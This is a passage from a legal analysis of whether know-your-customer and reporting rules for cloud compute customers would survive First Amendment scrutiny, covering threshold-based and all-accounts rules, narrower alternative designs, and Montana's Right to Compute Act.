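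The government would also have to restate its interest, since the danger of foreign espionage does not justify requiring a report on a company in San Francisco. It would argue that a model capable of helping people make biological weapons is dangerous no matter who trains it. Egan and Heim make this argument, and add that officials who see more of the industry will regulate it better. The second reason is much weaker, because a general wish to be well informed resembles the administrative convenience that California relied on in *Bonta*. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a cable television case, four justices wrote that the government must show that the harms it fears are real, not merely conjectural. A court would probably accept the weapons argument if the government supported it with tests of actual models.

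The best objection to the rule's fit is that the government could ask developers directly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers, unlike the vetoed SB 1047. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, the New York law applies in practice to a handful of companies. If those companies already identify themselves to state officials, a court may question what a second report from their cloud provider adds.

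A know-your-customer rule would add a check on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing compute rules rely on developers' own figures, whereas a cloud operator has its own record of the chip-hours. The RAISE Act's full duties also apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, so a secretive new company with rich investors and no sales could train a very large model without coming under them. These gaps are real, but the government would still have to show that it had considered the alternative of regulating developers directly. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a case about protests outside abortion clinics, the Supreme Court held that a state could not choose a broad rule just because it was easier to enforce.

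A facial challenge to the large-run rule would probably fail because the rule would mostly identify businesses, and its purpose depends on knowing who they are. The rule in *Bonta*, by contrast, had the same defects whenever California applied it. Consortia and nonprofits could seek individual exemptions from the large-run rule.

The prediction may not hold for long. As prices fall, a fixed threshold reaches more customers and the burden grows. Some of the newly covered models may no longer be unusual or dangerous. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a dispute over wartime rent control, the Supreme Court said a law that depends on certain facts can become invalid when those facts change. A customer who is reported in 2030 could make that argument even if the rule had survived a challenge in 2027.

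### Evasion and smaller models

Both threshold rules have gaps, and challengers would say that a rule the worst customers can avoid mainly burdens everyone else.

- A foreign customer could rent through an American shell company. Operators can look for the real owners, but that means collecting more names and addresses, including those of people who own perfectly ordinary companies.
- It could go through a reseller, unless resellers had to check customers too, as the 2024 proposal would require.
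- It could use a foreign cloud. American reporting rules would generally not reach one, although the export rule of November 2026 can restrict the supply of advanced chips to it.
- It could divide a training run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that splitting a large run to avoid reporting is feasible but that the cost rises steeply toward 10^26 operations, and recommends that governments register computing clusters as well.

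A customer that divides its work among several operators has billing records with each, so the operators could detect the pattern by comparing records. Egan and Heim want them to cooperate like this, and want the government to explain how competitors can share information without violating antitrust law. Better detection would then mean less privacy for customers, because companies they had never dealt with would learn about their accounts.

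A developer may also reach a dangerous capability with less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 operations of training in one design might require only 10^24 in another if the finished model does more work each time it answers, for instance by generating many candidates and selecting the best. A training run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million. Neither the EU AI Act's threshold nor the one in the revoked US executive order counts the computing a model uses when it answers.

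Gaps alone do not make a rule unconstitutional. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, even though they could still raise it through committees. The Court said that a state need not address every aspect of a problem at once. Large gaps can suggest that the government's stated purpose is not its real one, but here there is a more innocent explanation, since a threshold high enough to leave ordinary customers alone will also miss some dangerous projects.

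The government could close most of these gaps by lowering the threshold and identifying more people, but if it kept lowering the threshold for that reason, it would end up with the all-accounts rule.

### The all-accounts rule

This rule makes every customer prove who they are, and it makes the operator tell the government what its customers are doing. A court should analyze these two requirements separately.

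The identity check is easier to defend. A hacker needs only a cheap server to attack a hospital, so a check that applied only above a compute threshold would be useless against that threat. Banks already identify their customers, however small the account. The government would also cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court treated proof of age as an incidental burden on adults, and would argue that a customer who gives a name to rent a server reveals only a purchase.

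The challengers would answer that many small customers reveal associations when they identify themselves. A volunteer collective might have to name whoever pays for its server, and perhaps the other people who control it. The challengers could cite *Watchtower*, but that case protected people who wanted to speak, whereas cloud customers want to rent equipment. Because of that difference, most courts would probably apply rational-basis or intermediate scrutiny to the identity check, unless a customer could show that the check burdened its members.

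The purpose reports are much more vulnerable. A church's report might say that it stores sermons and counseling notes, and a campaign group's might say that it is analyzing police misconduct. The government would then have a list of organizations and their causes, with the names of the people in charge. In *Amazon.com v. Lay*, a district court objected to the state linking people's names to what they read. That ruling does not bind other courts, and server time is not a book, but the purpose reports would similarly link names to causes. Exacting scrutiny would probably apply at least to reports on expressive associations.

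The rules fit their purpose poorly. Suppose that American operators have one million customers, which is surely too low, and that 30 of them are training models above 10^26 operations. The government would collect reports on about 33,000 customers for each one it wanted to find. In *Bonta*, the Court found a dramatic mismatch even though there may have been one complaint for every 50 renewals.

The government could fairly object that this ratio leaves out hackers and sanctioned companies, who use small accounts. But hackers are also the most likely to lie about their purpose, for example by writing "web hosting" where an honest charity would describe its work in detail. An operator could test such answers only by watching what customers do, which would raise the search problems that come with inspecting their data.

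It is less certain that a court would strike down the purpose reports for everyone. Under *Bonta*, a challenger could argue that the flaw is the same in every case, because the government demands a description from customers it has no reason to suspect. The government would cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court set aside appeals court rulings on two state social media laws because the courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications. Most reports would describe shops, payroll systems and games, and a business such as an online shoe store has no membership to keep private.

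*Bonta* is the better guide if the rule covers nonprofits and individuals with no exceptions, since the number of protected groups would then be large in absolute terms. Under *Moody*, the government has a reasonable chance of keeping the rule for businesses. Either way, a court would probably separate the identity check from the purpose reports, as courts usually do when part of a law can operate alone. It would uphold the identity check for most customers and strike down the purpose reports at least for groups that exist to speak, worship or campaign.

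### Narrower designs

California lost partly because its officials had never considered alternatives. The Commerce Department would have to take public comments on a new regulation, and before adopting it, the department could strengthen its position in an expected lawsuit by explaining in writing why it rejected each less intrusive design.

| Design | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
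| Operator keeps the records, and officials need legal process | The government holds no file on customers it does not suspect | Officials must already know whom to ask about |
| High threshold | Small groups stay out of the reports | Dangerous small models do too |
| Deletion dates | Old records cannot leak or serve a new purpose | Investigators may need them later |
| Limits on sharing | Reports do not reach agencies with other powers over the customer | Outsiders cannot easily check compliance |
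| Exemptions for groups at risk | People likely to suffer reprisals stay private | Criminals may pose as such a group |
| Privacy-preserving verification | The government learns one fact without seeing the rest | The technology is immature |

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records. The telephone companies kept the records instead, and the agency needed a court order based on a specific search term, such as a number, to get them. In 2018 the agency said it had received records it had no authority to collect, and it stopped using the replacement program soon afterward. Still, the change shows that an intelligence agency can work, at least for a time, without holding everyone's records itself.

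For compute, this design suits the identity check better than the large-run report, because the report is meant to warn officials before they know whom to suspect. As a compromise, the operator could first tell the department that an unnamed customer had passed 10^26 operations, and a judge would then decide whether the department needed the name. The Eighth Circuit suggested something similar for the tax protesters' bank records. So few companies work at that scale that officials could often guess the customer, but it would be harder to guess a donor or collaborator, whom the First Amendment is most likely to protect.

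A high threshold also has to be updated to stay high. Kumar and Manning considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. A relative threshold would keep the burden small, but a model doesn't become safe because someone has trained a bigger one. Customers also might not know the current threshold if the largest run was secret. An agency could avoid that by publishing a numerical threshold each year.

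Deletion dates and limits on sharing helped New York win *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law under which the state collected the names and addresses of patients who received certain addictive but legal drugs. The state received about 100,000 prescription forms a month. It locked them in a vault, destroyed them after five years and made it a crime to disclose patients' identities. In the first 20 months, officials used the data in only two investigations of patients.

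*Whalen* is the government's best precedent for collecting records before it suspects anyone. But the patients in that case relied on a general right to privacy, and they had no common cause that the list would reveal. *Bonta* concerned freedom of association, and the Court gave little weight to a confidentiality rule that the state had often broken. A compute rule with real security and a five-year limit would be easier to defend than California's, but those protections would not justify collecting records that the government doesn't need.

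The most useful limit on sharing would bar agencies that fund, license or tax the customer from receiving reports, since the teachers in *Shelton v. Tucker* feared officials with that kind of power over them.

*Buckley v. Valeo* and *Brown v. Socialist Workers* support exemptions for groups at risk. But a group asking the Commerce Department for an exemption would have to tell the department why people dislike it. Applying to a judge under seal would be safer. The judge could also check that the group was real, and could hide supporters' names without exempting the training run.

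Privacy-preserving checks, such as chips that record only whether a run has passed a threshold, could eventually make some of these compromises unnecessary. A customer might also present a digital credential showing that it was not on a sanctions list, giving its name to the credential's issuer but not to the operator. It would be hard to fault the government for waiting until such tools work, but once they do, a rule that still requires every customer's passport would be harder to justify.

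Exacting scrutiny does not require an agency to adopt any of these designs, but they are evidence of whether its rule is a reasonable fit. An agency would struggle to show that fit if it included access logs when it could have left them out without losing anything.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

A state could face a stricter test under its own law. Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies to state and local government actions that restrict owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes. If such a restriction infringes on fundamental rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest."

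The definitions in the Montana test make it even stricter, close to strict scrutiny. An interest is compelling only if it is "of the highest order in protecting the public" and the government cannot achieve it through less restrictive means. The option of asking developers directly is one argument against the large-run rule under exacting scrutiny, but under the Montana test it could defeat a state version of the rule on its own, unless Montana proved that developers' own reports would not work.

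A challenger would first have to show that the Act covers identity checks, and the text can be read either way. The Act defines government actions to include any "condition" or "permit" that restricts the common or intended use of computing by its owner or the owner's invitees. Requiring identification to rent a server looks like a condition on use, and a cloud customer is arguably the operator's invitee. Montana would reply that a customer who gives a name can compute as much as before, and that renting a server anonymously is neither property nor expression.

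Montana could also argue that its interest is compelling. The Act lists four examples of compelling interests, including preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. National security and dangerous AI models are not among them, but the list is not exhaustive, and the preamble mentions industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing endanger public health and safety.

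The Act binds only state and local bodies and does not override federal law, so it could not stop a Commerce Department rule. It is also an ordinary statute, so the Montana Legislature could pass a know-your-customer law and exempt that law from the Act. This makes the Act more useful against a city or a state agency. Montana's constitution would be harder to avoid, because it expressly protects individual privacy unless the state shows a compelling interest.

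The early disputes under the Act concern land use, not identification. In Yellowstone County, residents wanted officials to block a proposed 5,000-acre data center. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) quotes the chair of the county commission as saying, "We don't know what we have the power to do." In November 2026, CubCloud AI sued the city of Missoula over a zoning change that blocks data center development in the city. The company says that the city has no compelling interest and that a blanket restriction is not narrowly tailored (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). A ruling could clarify how much evidence the Act requires, though an identity check, unlike a ban on building, may not count as a restriction.

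New Hampshire considered a similar bill in 2026. NetChoice, a technology trade association that supported it, described the bill's test as strict scrutiny in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) reports that the bill did not become law and was sent for interim study.
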